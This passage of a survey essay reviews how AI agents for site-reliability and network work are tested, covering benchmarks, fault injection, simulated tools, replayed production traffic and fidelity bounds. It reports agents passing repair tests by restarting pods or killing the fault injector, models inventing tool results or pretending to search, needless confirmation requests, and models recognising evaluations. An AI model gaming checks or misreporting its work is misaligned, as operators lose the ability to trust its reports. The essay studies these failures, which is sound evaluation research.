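*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) objects that most of these faults are simple application errors in an otherwise quiet system. It also points out ways to cheat. In both benchmarks, the program that causes the fault runs in a pod (a small group of containers) that the agent can find and switch off. In ITBench, an agent can pass 8 of 18 repair problems by restarting pods in a loop, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place. These successes wouldn't transfer to production, where there is no such program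 to switch off and the defect would cause trouble again.

SREGym runs its 90 problems on live Kubernetes applications with generated user traffic, and it hides the fault-injecting programs from the agent. The agent can query logs, metrics such as processor load, and traces, which record a request's path through the services. It can also change the system with Kubernetes' own commands. The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades using nine yes/no questions. The grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The agent then repairs the system, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy again.

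The benchmark can also add noise, meaning short disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a pod that crashes and recovers. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did best, both diagnosing and repairing 60.7% of problems without noise and 53.7% with it. Noise lowered this combined rate for all four agents, by 1 to 15 percentage points. Agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and sometimes disregarded evidence they had found of the real cause.

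Thirteen problems have no counterpart in the older benchmarks. In one, a service abandons requests after 50 milliseconds and retries them up to 30 times. A brief processor slowdown makes the requests time out, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the slowdown ends. Agents usually found the bad retry settings, but none connected them with the shortage of processing power. In another, a disk returns occasional read errors. Claude Code and Stratus, an agent designed for SRE work, blamed the application in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk.

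In the quiet system, Claude Code's combined rate was 60.8% on problems from the older benchmarks and 28.2% on the 13 new ones. With noise, it scored 52.0% on the older problems and 48.7% on the new ones. Each rate for the new problems comes from only 39 runs, so the rise from 28.2% to 48.7% could be chance. OpenAI's Codex and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 did far worse on the new problems with or without noise, so the new problems are probably harder, but it is unclear by how much.

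SREGym has no separate score for damage. An agent fails the repair check if it leaves the system unhealthy, but not if it interrupts users before it succeeds. Such interruptions are quite possible, because restarts made up 29 to 40% of the changes by Claude Code and Codex, and agents repaired 22 to 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, in some cases by trying one change after another. According to Zhou and colleagues, AIOpsLab has no safety score either. Their own Kubernetes task does, and it counts deleting a running pod as a safety violation because the deletion immediately disrupts a service.

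### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

All the repair benchmarks described so far rely on fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose so that the tester knows exactly what is wrong and can repeat it. Many testers use chaos engineering tools, which companies developed to see how their services cope with failures. These tools might kill a process, drop packets or slow down a processor. Clark and colleagues argue that this produces symptoms without a defect, so the only way to repair the system is to stop the tool. Six of ITBench's 36 SRE scenarios work this way. SREGym mostly injects defects that an agent can repair, such as a wrong port number in a configuration file.

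*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how difficult the older collections of injected faults are. The researchers wrote a deliberately simple diagnostic method that raises an alert when a measurement passes a threshold, responses slow down sharply or error messages pile up, and then blames the service with the most alerts. They compared it with a leading published method on each of 11 datasets. The simple method ranked the right service first more often on seven of them.

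Six of these datasets come from *RCAEval* (2024), a benchmark with 735 failure cases and 11 fault types. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) notes that the benchmark's faults come from chaos engineering. On those six datasets, the crude method was right 58% of the time on average, and the published method 24%. The comparison somewhat favors the crude method, because the published one uses only metrics, not logs or traces.

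The crude method does well because most of the faults stay in the service where the tester put them. In 68% of 737 cases, only the faulty service had pronounced symptoms, so it was also the one with the most alerts. In another 18%, no service had pronounced symptoms. In the remaining 14%, other services had stronger symptoms than the faulty one.

Fang and colleagues then built a harder benchmark on a train-booking application with 50 services. They injected 9,152 faults and kept the 1,430 (about 16%) that users would have noticed. Eleven published methods ranked the right service first in only 21% of cases on average, and the best did so in 37%. These were conventional algorithms, so the figures don't apply directly to language-model agents. They are consistent with *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), which evaluates 21 diagnostic methods and finds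 that results on synthetic data may not reflect performance in real systems.

A harder benchmark isn't necessarily more realistic. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of faults may differ from production's, and they left out subtler faults by keeping only those with a clear effect on users. Comparing injected faults with incident records would test realism more directly. Such records exist for networks, and the injected faults don't match them well. Many of ByteDance's incidents, for example, involved vendor-specific behaviour or altered AS paths. NetArena's routing task injects plausible faults: disabled forwarding, disabled interfaces, missing or wrong addresses, blocked traffic and wrong routes. But it uses a single Linux router, which cannot reproduce a disagreement between two makers' devices.

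### Failures recorded in real systems

Another approach is to give agents records of past failures. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 335 failures from a telecom database system, a bank and an online market, together with 68 GB of telemetry (metrics, logs and traces). The agent has to identify which component failed, when or why, or some combination, within a half-hour window. The agent cannot change anything, so the benchmark tests only diagnosis and cannot measure harm. The best agent at the time, which used Claude 3.5, solved 11.34% of the cases.

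These 335 cases come from an annual competition. The collection originally had 412, but three engineers removed 77 in which the telemetry was missing, revealed no cause or contradicted the recorded cause. The remaining cases are therefore not a random sample of failures, and an agent in production would also have to deal with cases like those removed.

The faults also may not all have arisen naturally. Xu and colleagues describe them as real-world failures, but *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, a critique by the vendor Traversal, describes one of the bank cases, high memory use on a database server, as an injected fault. It also finds no visible onset of the fault in the telemetry. If Traversal is right, at least part of OpenRCA combines telemetry from real systems with artificial faults, and the engineers' filtering left in at least one case that is impossible to diagnose.

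Scores have risen since then, largely because newer agents know more about the particular systems. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports that an agent called RCAFlow solves 34 to 47% of the cases, depending on the system, but only 10 to 16% without its knowledge base. In their own experiment, Gopal and Krishnan derived rules from labelled failures on one deployment of the online market and gave them to an agent working on a second deployment with the same layout, which raised its score from 14.1% to 35.9%. Rules that a model wrote from the names of the faults and metrics alone raised it only to 19.2%. *DataTrace*, from November 2026, still reports that strong models solve well under half of OpenRCA's cases.

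This makes it hard to predict production performance from a score on an unfamiliar system. An agent that does badly in the test might do much better with the operator's own troubleshooting notes, and an agent that has learned the test system's quirks may lose that advantage in production.

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returned to injected faults. Because testers cause these faults themselves, they know where each one started and can verify each step by which it spread to the symptom. On 500 test cases, 11 models found the exact set of root causes an average of 20.7% of the time. They named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected that service to the symptom through a verified chain of causes in only 61.5%. An agent that names the right service for the wrong reason could still choose a harmful repair. The original OpenRCA has telemetry from systems in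 real use but some doubtful labels, while OpenRCA 2.0 has reliable labels but faults that may not be typical.

### Conditions the environments leave out

Zhou and colleagues do not claim that success in NetArena means an agent is ready for production. They list noisy monitoring, missing instruments, gradual drift in operations and hidden dependencies among the conditions that are hard to reproduce. Researchers have measured the effect of only a few such conditions on agents, usually in simplified form.

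| Condition | Closest thing tested | Reported effect on agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated disturbances | Noise in SREGym | Combined success falls by 1 to 15 points |
| Long history | Rules from earlier failures, in Gopal and Krishnan's experiment | Success rises from 14.1% to 35.9% |
| Partial outages | Occasional disk errors in SREGym | No correct diagnosis by Stratus or Claude Code |
| Live users | Generated traffic in SREGym | Heavy load helps cause the retry failure; no separate measurement |
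| Clock skew (servers' clocks disagree) | One of the fault types in the train-booking benchmark | None; the study tested conventional algorithms |
| Slow failures | Nothing longer than about half an hour | None |
| Other operators | Nothing | None |

Time limits largely explain the lack of slow failures. SREGym stops an agent after 30 minutes, OpenRCA's windows last 30 minutes, and the train-booking benchmark records four minutes of normal operation followed by four minutes of failure. A memory leak that takes a week to fill a server's memory can't develop in that time. A tester could start the run on the sixth day of the leak, but would have to supply consistent logs and metrics for the earlier days, because an agent may well look at them.

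Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models for optical network O&M* that an optical network typically stays in service for more than 20 years, so it ends up with devices from different makers and generations. NetConfArena has no tasks involving rollback (undoing a change that has gone wrong) or networks that mix different makers' devices. Its developers plan to add tasks that start from an old configuration conflicting with the goal.

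None of these environments includes other people. According to Li and colleagues, network engineers and field technicians have to work together to repair a failed optical link. They often relay details by voice, and a misunderstanding can delay the repair or cause a second fault. In the R1 example, a colleague might take R2 out of service just after the agent has checked it. NetConfArena has no such colleague, so an agent that checks R2 only once, at the start, would do as well there as one that checks again before it shuts down the session.

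## Simulated tool responses and replayed production traffic

Building a working copy takes a lot of engineering, even without routers. AppWorld, a test environment made of everyday apps, took 14 months, about 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 automated tests to build, according to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026). Having a second language model, the tool simulator, make up each reply from the agent's command and a description of the tool takes much less work. A tester can then create a new system just by describing it.

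An early example is ToolEmu, from *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong et al., 2024). GPT-4 wrote the replies for 36 sets of tools in 144 test cases, and another model call graded the agent's conduct. ToolEmu runs none of the tools' software, so despite its name it is not an emulator like CrystalNet. Human annotators checked the failures it found and judged that 68.8% would be valid failures in the real world. In the rest, either the simulated replies were unrealistic or the grader was wrong.

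Ruan and colleagues also took seven severe failures from the simulated terminal and reproduced six of them on a real one. ToolEmu was therefore a good way to find candidate failures for a person to check, but a poor way to estimate a harm rate, since nearly a third of the failures it counted were not valid and the human check did not measure how many real failures it missed.

### How a deleted file comes back

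A real server stores its state on disk, but a tool simulator has to infer that state from text, which in the simplest arrangement is the tool's description and the transcript so far. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup to free disk space and lists the same directory forty commands later. If the simulator overlooks the deletion or copies an earlier listing, the file reappears. The agent might reasonably conclude that its command failed and try a more forceful one, and the tester would record a destructive action that a real server would not have provoked.

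The usual way to keep simulated replies consistent is to keep a separate record of the state. The simulator in *SynthTools* (2025) first checks whether a call is valid and returns an error if it isn't. For a valid call, it writes a reply that fits the recorded state of the task. If the record lacks the needed information, the simulator generates realistic details, which a later reply can contradict unless somebody adds them to the record. *Gecko* (2026) similarly keeps a compact summary of what earlier calls changed.

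Chuang and colleagues at PayPal use a separate model to keep the record. Each of their test scenarios starts with a list of facts, such as a customer's balance. After every tool call, the tracking model rereads the whole history and writes out the current state, which the tool simulator reads before it replies. Rereading everything is slower than updating the previous record, but it stops one mistake from carrying over into every later step.

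With this arrangement, the simulated tools invented unsupported information in 1.33% of runs. The rate rose to 3.61% when GPT-4o, a weaker model, kept the record, and also rose when the researchers deleted some of the starting facts. Human annotators judged the tracked state correct in 92% of 50 sampled steps. That is fairly good for an online shop, but an error in about one step in twelve would be a serious problem in a long maintenance job, where every step depends on the ones before.

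The choice of models also affects the scores. Chuang and colleagues tried three combinations of models for the simulated tools and the judge. GPT-5's success rate ranged from 75.8% to 86.6%, but the order of the five agents they tested stayed the same. *Gecko* reports that a language-model judge recognised 96.7% of successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, although it caught 87.5% of failures in both cases.

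### Right reply, wrong state

Keeping a record doesn't help if the simulator misreads it or updates it wrongly. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for these errors on small software environments such as a fund manager and a login service. Each model was given the current state, the agent's call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the reply and every change to the state. The researchers ran the real code to get the right answers.

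The models almost always left the state unchanged when a call required no change, but they did much worse when it required one. On a larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes tested, they got the new state exactly right for 53 to 81% of calls that changed one item, but only 1 to 6% of calls that changed five. Letting the models reason first made little difference on the original set, where even the best model then got only about a quarter of the state-changing calls right.

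One worked case reverses the deleted-file example. The state clearly showed a task in progress, and the agent asked to mark it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro invented another task that had to finish first, and MiniMax-M2.7 could not find the task.

Those replies at least look like errors, but more often the reply is exactly right and the state behind it is wrong. For calls that should have changed five items, GLM-5, a model from Zhipu AI, wrote exactly the right reply 85 times out of 100 but got the state right 5 times. The agent sees a normal confirmation and has no reason to suspect a problem until a later command depends on the change.

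The scoring is stricter than an agent test would need. In one case, Qwen3.5 identified all five changes and failed only because a timestamp was 34 seconds off. But timestamps and other values generated at runtime appeared in just 23 to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Leaving out new records was a more troublesome error. When such a call should have created a record, the failing models omitted it 68 to 79% of the time. An agent that checked the log for its last action might therefore find no entry.

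Shutting down a BGP session changes the session's status, removes the routes learned over it, updates the forwarding table and adds a line to the log. A simulator could confirm the shutdown correctly but still list the old routes in its next reply. An agent that checked its work would then see contradictory evidence and might start repairing a fault that isn't there, so the test would favour a less careful agent that never checked.

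Liu and colleagues supplied the correct state before every call, so mistakes could not build up as they can in a real run. If a simulator handled each change correctly 95% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, only about 36% of runs would still be consistent after 20 changes. Model-written replies are therefore best suited to short tests in which little changes, such as whether an agent asks for approval before taking another team's credits.

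### Replaying real conversations

Better bookkeeping cannot tell a tester how common an invented scenario is in production, which a harm rate depends on. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes its scenarios from production instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
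2. Let the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit over the new responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Random sampling accounts for *p(c)* in the formula for the production harm rate, *H = Σ p(c) · h(c)*. Common situations appear in the sample more often than rare ones, so a plain average over the responses is already weighted correctly, provided that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

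The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who allow this use of their data. The sample leaves out business accounts, coding agents, programs that call the model directly and conversations with file attachments. The researchers tracked 20 categories, of which eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine concern conduct, mostly forms of dishonesty such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

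GPT-5 graded the responses both before and after release, so a match between forecast and outcome shows that the simulation predicted the grader's verdicts. If the grader fails to detect some kind of lie, that lie goes uncounted in both sets of responses and the forecast still looks accurate.

The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The main results use the second set, so the forecasts are blind but not entirely pre-release. The team made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

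### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest prediction is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing method, which tests each model on difficult prompts that had drawn bad responses from earlier models. Nine of the 20 categories have such prompts. Among cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% and the older method in 54%.

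Those percentages represent 12 and 7 of 13 cases. Three of the older method's six misses concern extremist content, where the difficult prompts drew no bad responses from either model, so the method detected no change. This is a weakness of the older method, but it differs from predicting a change that turns out to be wrong. Including the smaller changes, the scores were 20 and 16 out of 27.

The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, the simulation would typically predict about 7 or 15 occurrences.

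In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, but using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast, without any simulation, gives about 0.87. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the simulation forecasts well. Some categories are always far more common than others, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will have a high correlation. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts about 322 times per 100,000 responses and produced extremist content about 5 times.

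The formal test gave a similar result. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes from one model to the next. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the data didn't support the hypothesis. A second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat rate estimates from the difficult prompts, and it did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the result as confirmation.

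A few categories show how the two approaches differ. Rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour of GPT-5.4 | Real rate | Simulation (error) | Assuming no change (error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 206.8 | 198.2 (1.0×) | 65.0 (3.2×) |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 (1.3×) | 45.0 (2.6×) |
| Fabricating facts | 322.3 | 127.2 (2.5×) | 267.7 (1.2×) |
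| Extremist content | 4.6 | 1.3 (3.5×) | 0.9 (5.1×) |
| Using the browser as a calculator while claiming to search | 35.2 | 1.7 (21×) | 11.0 (3.2×) |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method, because the simulation predicted almost exactly that lying about tools would become three times as common with GPT-5.4. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed little. Nobody knows before release which group a category will fall into. A developer could still use the simulation alongside the no-change assumption, and treat a large predicted change as a reason to investigate before release.

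### The 21-fold miss

The last row is the worst forecast in the GPT-5.4 study. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour calculator hacking. The model opens its browser tool to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had searched the web. They measure errors by dividing the larger rate by the smaller:

*error = max(predicted / actual, actual / predicted)*

Here the ratio is 35.2 / 1.7, or about 21. A forecast of 35.2 for a behaviour that occurred 1.7 times would have the same error, so they call the measure symmetric. A perfect forecast scores 1. The ratio would be infinite for a category with no cases, so they first add half a case to each count and one to the number of responses. Zero cases in 100,000 responses then becomes a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000.

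A ratio is a sensible measure for rare harms because the difference between two small rates can look negligible. Here the difference is 33.5 per 100,000, or about 0.03 percentage points, but a company that expected 170 cases in ten million responses would have had 3,520.

A ratio can also mislead. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of 2.5 but missed 195 cases per 100,000, almost six times as many as the calculator forecast did. The ratio also gives false alarms and missed dangers equal weight. For an agent with access to routers, underpredicting outages by a factor of 21 would be far worse than overpredicting them by the same factor. Neither number measures how large the outages are.

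### Environment error and shifted inputs

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because the simulation differs from production, or because people start new kinds of conversation once the new model is out. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, on conversations taken from its own production traffic. This gives three rates for each category:

- *A*, GPT-5.4 in the simulation, continuing conversations from GPT-5.2's time. This is the forecast.
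- *B*, GPT-5.4 in the simulation, continuing conversations from its own time.
- *C*, GPT-5.4 in production.

*B* and *C* involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so a difference between them comes from the environment. *A* and *B* involve the same model and environment, so a difference there comes from the change in inputs. The two ratios multiply to give the whole error:

*A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)*

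Errors from replaying old conversations and from simulating tool responses can offset each other, so a forecast can be right by luck. For example, the old conversations might make a behaviour look twice as common as it is, while the simulation makes it look half as common.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, the shift in inputs can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5, and the environment must account for at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the simulated responses with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. If they are right, much of the worst error came from an ordinary engineering problem that choosing better conversations would not have prevented.

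An operator who tests a network agent could split the error in the same way. After a month in production, the operator would replay that month's tickets in the emulator with the same agent and compare the harm rates. If the agent shuts sessions too early in 2% of replayed drains and 6% of real ones, the environment error is a threefold underestimate. This method requires enough real failures to estimate their rate, and the operator wants to avoid those failures.

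Shifting inputs were a smaller problem in this study but might become a larger one. The typical category varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations. OpenAI used the same method before releasing GPT-5.5 and warned that both the traffic and the way it processes that traffic drift over time.

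### Whether the model recognises the replay

Replayed conversations began with real users, so they should look less like tests than invented conversations do. To check this, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts from GPT-5.2 to another copy of the model and asked whether each came from production or an evaluation. The copy labelled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional evaluations included well-known coding and mathematics tests and tests for scheming and cheating. Many contained obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". The real conversations that the copy mistook for tests mostly came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

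A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it while working, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating its alignment. They found these in 0.018% of production conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests. Broader reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12% of production conversations and 62 to 76% of alignment-test runs. On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for production.

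This is good evidence for chat, where the replay is almost entirely real text and the model adds one response. It doesn't automatically carry over to agents, because an agent's environment responds to its actions, and each simulated response is another chance for the model to detect the simulation.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent's work can involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files or contact other services. Rebuilding all of those services is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model use the real ones is too risky. Williams and colleagues therefore tried a tool simulator on roughly 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each run, and GPT-5.4 wrote the replies to its commands with the help of four things:

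- The original run. If GPT-5.5 issues a command that GPT-5.4 also issued, it can get the recorded reply. This also preserves brief network faults and similar problems, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- The code as it was at the time, in a container. The simulator can actually run any command that doesn't need the network or other outside systems.
- A searchable collection of commands and replies from other conversations.
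- Read-only access to network services.

The container makes this setup partly an emulator. It has a real file system, so a file the agent deletes there stays deleted. The language model has to make up replies only for things outside the container.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another GPT-5.4-based model the shared beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. At 50%, this realism win rate means the judge cannot tell the two apart. Each aid improved the result by itself. Over eight rounds, the researchers also used agents to rewrite the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn, so that each adapted to changes in the other.

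The judge easily detected the unaided simulator but found almost no cues for detecting the fully equipped one. A different judge might still find some, because this judge and the simulator used the same underlying model and may have the same blind spots. Also, a judge that reads transcripts measures whether replies are plausible, and Liu and colleagues' results show that a reply can be plausible even when the state is wrong.

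A more direct check compares the agent's behaviour with simulated and real tools. When GPT-5.4 redid its own runs with simulated tools, OpenAI reported that its rates of misbehaviour agreed with the real ones "just about, within error bars". This was the easiest case, because a model repeating its own work will often issue commands that already have a recorded reply. GPT-5.5 was more likely to issue different commands, for which the recording is less helpful. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues don't compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release.

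A network operator could assemble similar aids for the R1 ticket: a recording of an earlier drain, an emulator loaded with that day's configuration, a collection of past router output, and read-only access to the live routers. If the agent shuts down R1's session in the simulation and then asks for the routing table, the live router will still list the session as up because it never received the command. Unless the simulator corrects for everything the agent has changed, the agent will see the same kind of contradiction as with the deleted file, even though the live router's data is genuine.

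### What a replay can miss

Most of this evidence comes from single responses in chat. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but this may not hold for agents that operate routers, because a router's state usually depends more on the last command than a chat user's next message depends on the model's exact wording. If an operator replayed the R1 ticket up to the point where the agent has lowered the preferences, a single response would show whether the agent waits or shuts the session. It would not show what the agent does when convergence takes longer than expected, because the recording contains only what the earlier agent saw.

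Replayed traffic also contains only the tasks people gave the old model. People who get a more capable agent tend to give it harder work and more permissions, and none of those situations are in the old logs. The researchers say their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

People outside the company may also be unable to get the data. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replay correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. That is useful for an outside auditor of a chatbot, but the researchers caution that somebody would have to check separately whether public data works for agents.

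So far, the automated audit has caught one new kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1. The audit was applied to that model in retrospect and would have found the behaviour before release. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, the researchers could claim to detect a new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about one response in 35,000, assuming the audit never overlooks a behaviour with ten or more examples in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit for already listed behaviours at about one message in 200,000.

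Serious accidents are often rarer than that. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Operators have far fewer records. A provider that replayed all 10,000 of its drains from the past year would have about an 18% chance of seeing a mistake that an agent makes once in 50,000 drains. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and reducing their weight in the average. The provider could replay every drain in which R2 was already in trouble and only a few of the others. This would make much better use of the records, but the provider would have to know in advance which situations are risky.

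## Which differences can overturn a safety result

A provider can't check every difference between a copy of its network and production, so it has to know which ones could change the result. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization*, suggest judging a copy by what the agent experiences in it. They call this task-centric fidelity and contrast it with the usual practice of checking each component's accuracy separately.

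### Two systems from the agent's side

Tao and colleagues describe the real network and its twin as two decision processes, each with four parts. For the R1 ticket, these are:

- **States.** A state is the information the agent uses to decide. For a language model, this is everything in its context, such as the ticket, its earlier commands and the routers' replies.
- **Actions.** These are the commands the agent can issue, such as lowering a preference, waiting or shutting the session.
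- **Transitions.** These are the probabilities of each possible next state after an action. If the agent waits 30 seconds, R2's route might appear in 99% of cases in the emulator and 90% in production.
- **Rewards.** A reward scores the outcome, for example −1 if the agent shuts the session while a destination has no other route, and 0 otherwise.

They then compute a mismatch score, which estimates how far the long-term rewards could drift apart if someone took the same actions in both systems. It takes the action for which the two differ most, and adds the gap in immediate reward to the gap in where that action leads. Later gaps count too, at a discount. In *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks* (2025), the same researchers prove that the score limits how far an agent trained in the twin can fall short of the best possible agent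 on the real network:

*shortfall in production ≤ 2d / (1 − γ) + (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) × shortfall in the twin*

Here *d* is the largest mismatch between any state and its counterpart in the twin, and *γ* is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay. With *γ* = 0.99, a mismatch of 0.001 could add 0.2 to the shortfall. The proof applies only when both systems have the same states and actions, so it doesn't cover a twin that lacks a command or a kind of failure.

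Tao and colleagues tested the score on a small wireless network with a surveillance camera, a gaming laptop and a phone streaming live video. They built 100 twins of varying quality from 36 hours of data, trained an agent in each to divide the radio capacity, and ran all 100 agents on the real network. Agents from twins with lower mismatch scores had better worst-case performance. How accurately a twin predicted the next moment's traffic was a much weaker guide to its agent's performance, and several twins that predicted well produced poor agents. Trying only the agents from the five lowest-scoring twins gave a result about as good as trying all 100.

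That experiment concerned throughput on one testbed. A safety tester would have to include the harm in the reward, because a throughput score would barely change if a drain cut off one customer in a thousand runs. Language models make the comparison harder because two transcripts are rarely identical word for word. Tao and colleagues suggest having the model compress each prompt into a short numerical summary and comparing the summaries. If the summary omits a detail that the agent reacts to, the score will look better than it should.

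### Small errors over many steps

A simpler bound shows how small differences accumulate. An outcome of a step includes both the reply that the agent sees and whether anyone has lost service. Let *e* be the largest difference, at any step, between the probabilities that the two systems give to the same set of outcomes after the same history and the same command. The set can hold one outcome or many, such as every reply in which R2's route is missing. The argument then runs as follows:

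1. At each step, the two sets of probabilities overlap by at least 1 − *e*. One can therefore imagine running the two systems side by side so that they produce the same outcome with at least that probability.
2. As long as the outcomes have matched, the agent has read the same text in both systems, so it is equally likely to choose any given command next.
3. After *T* steps, the two runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − *e*)^*T*.
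4. The harm can differ only in runs that have diverged, so the two harm rates differ by at most 1 − (1 − *e*)^*T*, which is never more than *T* × *e*.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. The curved form in step 4 follows *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which tracks the overlap between the two systems instead of adding up their errors.

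Suppose a maintenance job takes 200 steps and the emulator is excellent, with an *e* of 0.001. The simple bound is then 0.2 and the curved one is 0.18. An agent that did harm in 0.1% of test runs could therefore do harm in anywhere from none to about 18% of production runs, a range too wide to be useful to an operator. To bring the simple bound down to 0.1%, *e* would have to be at most five in a million. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that directly would take about 600,000 paired steps with no disagreements.

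Better mathematics won't help much, because Lobel and Parr give an example in which the difference is exactly as large as their bound allows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites this example as a reason to improve simulators instead of the analysis. To adapt it to the router ticket, suppose R2's link never fails in the emulator but has a one in 1,000 chance of failing at each step in production, with no alarm and no recovery. An agent that checks R2 once and shuts down R1's session 200 steps later does no harm in the test but cuts off customers in 18% of production runs.

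Most differences do far less damage than the worst case, which is what the bound covers. For example, a log entry with a different timestamp counts fully towards *e* but will rarely lead to an outage. To get a smaller bound, a tester has to show that particular differences don't affect the agent.

This is hardest for signs that appear only in a test. Suppose the command that shows a router's model always prints a virtual model name in the emulator and never does in production. That reply has probability 1 in the emulator and 0 in production, so *e* is 1 and the bound is uninformative, even if the emulator reproduces the traffic perfectly. The agent may well ignore the name, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

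### Conditions the copy cannot produce

The step-error bound assumes that the copy can reproduce every situation approximately. Often it cannot reproduce some of them at all, and extra runs then do little good. If an agent does no harm in 3,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is about 0.1%. Suppose, though, that 2% of production tasks involve a condition the emulator lacks, such as two makers' routers disagreeing about a route. The test contains no information about those tasks, so in the worst case the agent does harm in all of them. With *m* for the missing share of tasks and *n* for the number of clean runs, the limit for production is:

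*harm rate ≤ (1 − m) × 3/n + m*

This comes to about 2.1%. Ten times as many runs would lower it only to 2.01%, but halving the missing share would lower it to 1.1%.

The formula assumes that the checker catches every harm, that the runs are independent, and that the operator knows *m*. It also assumes that the tasks the emulator covers appear in the test as often as they do in production, and that the emulator reproduces them correctly. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) make a similar point about safety-critical software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They calculate that 4,602 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1% with 99% confidence, provided that failure detection is perfect and the tests represent real use. Running more tests reduces the statistical uncertainty, but not the doubt about those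 two assumptions.

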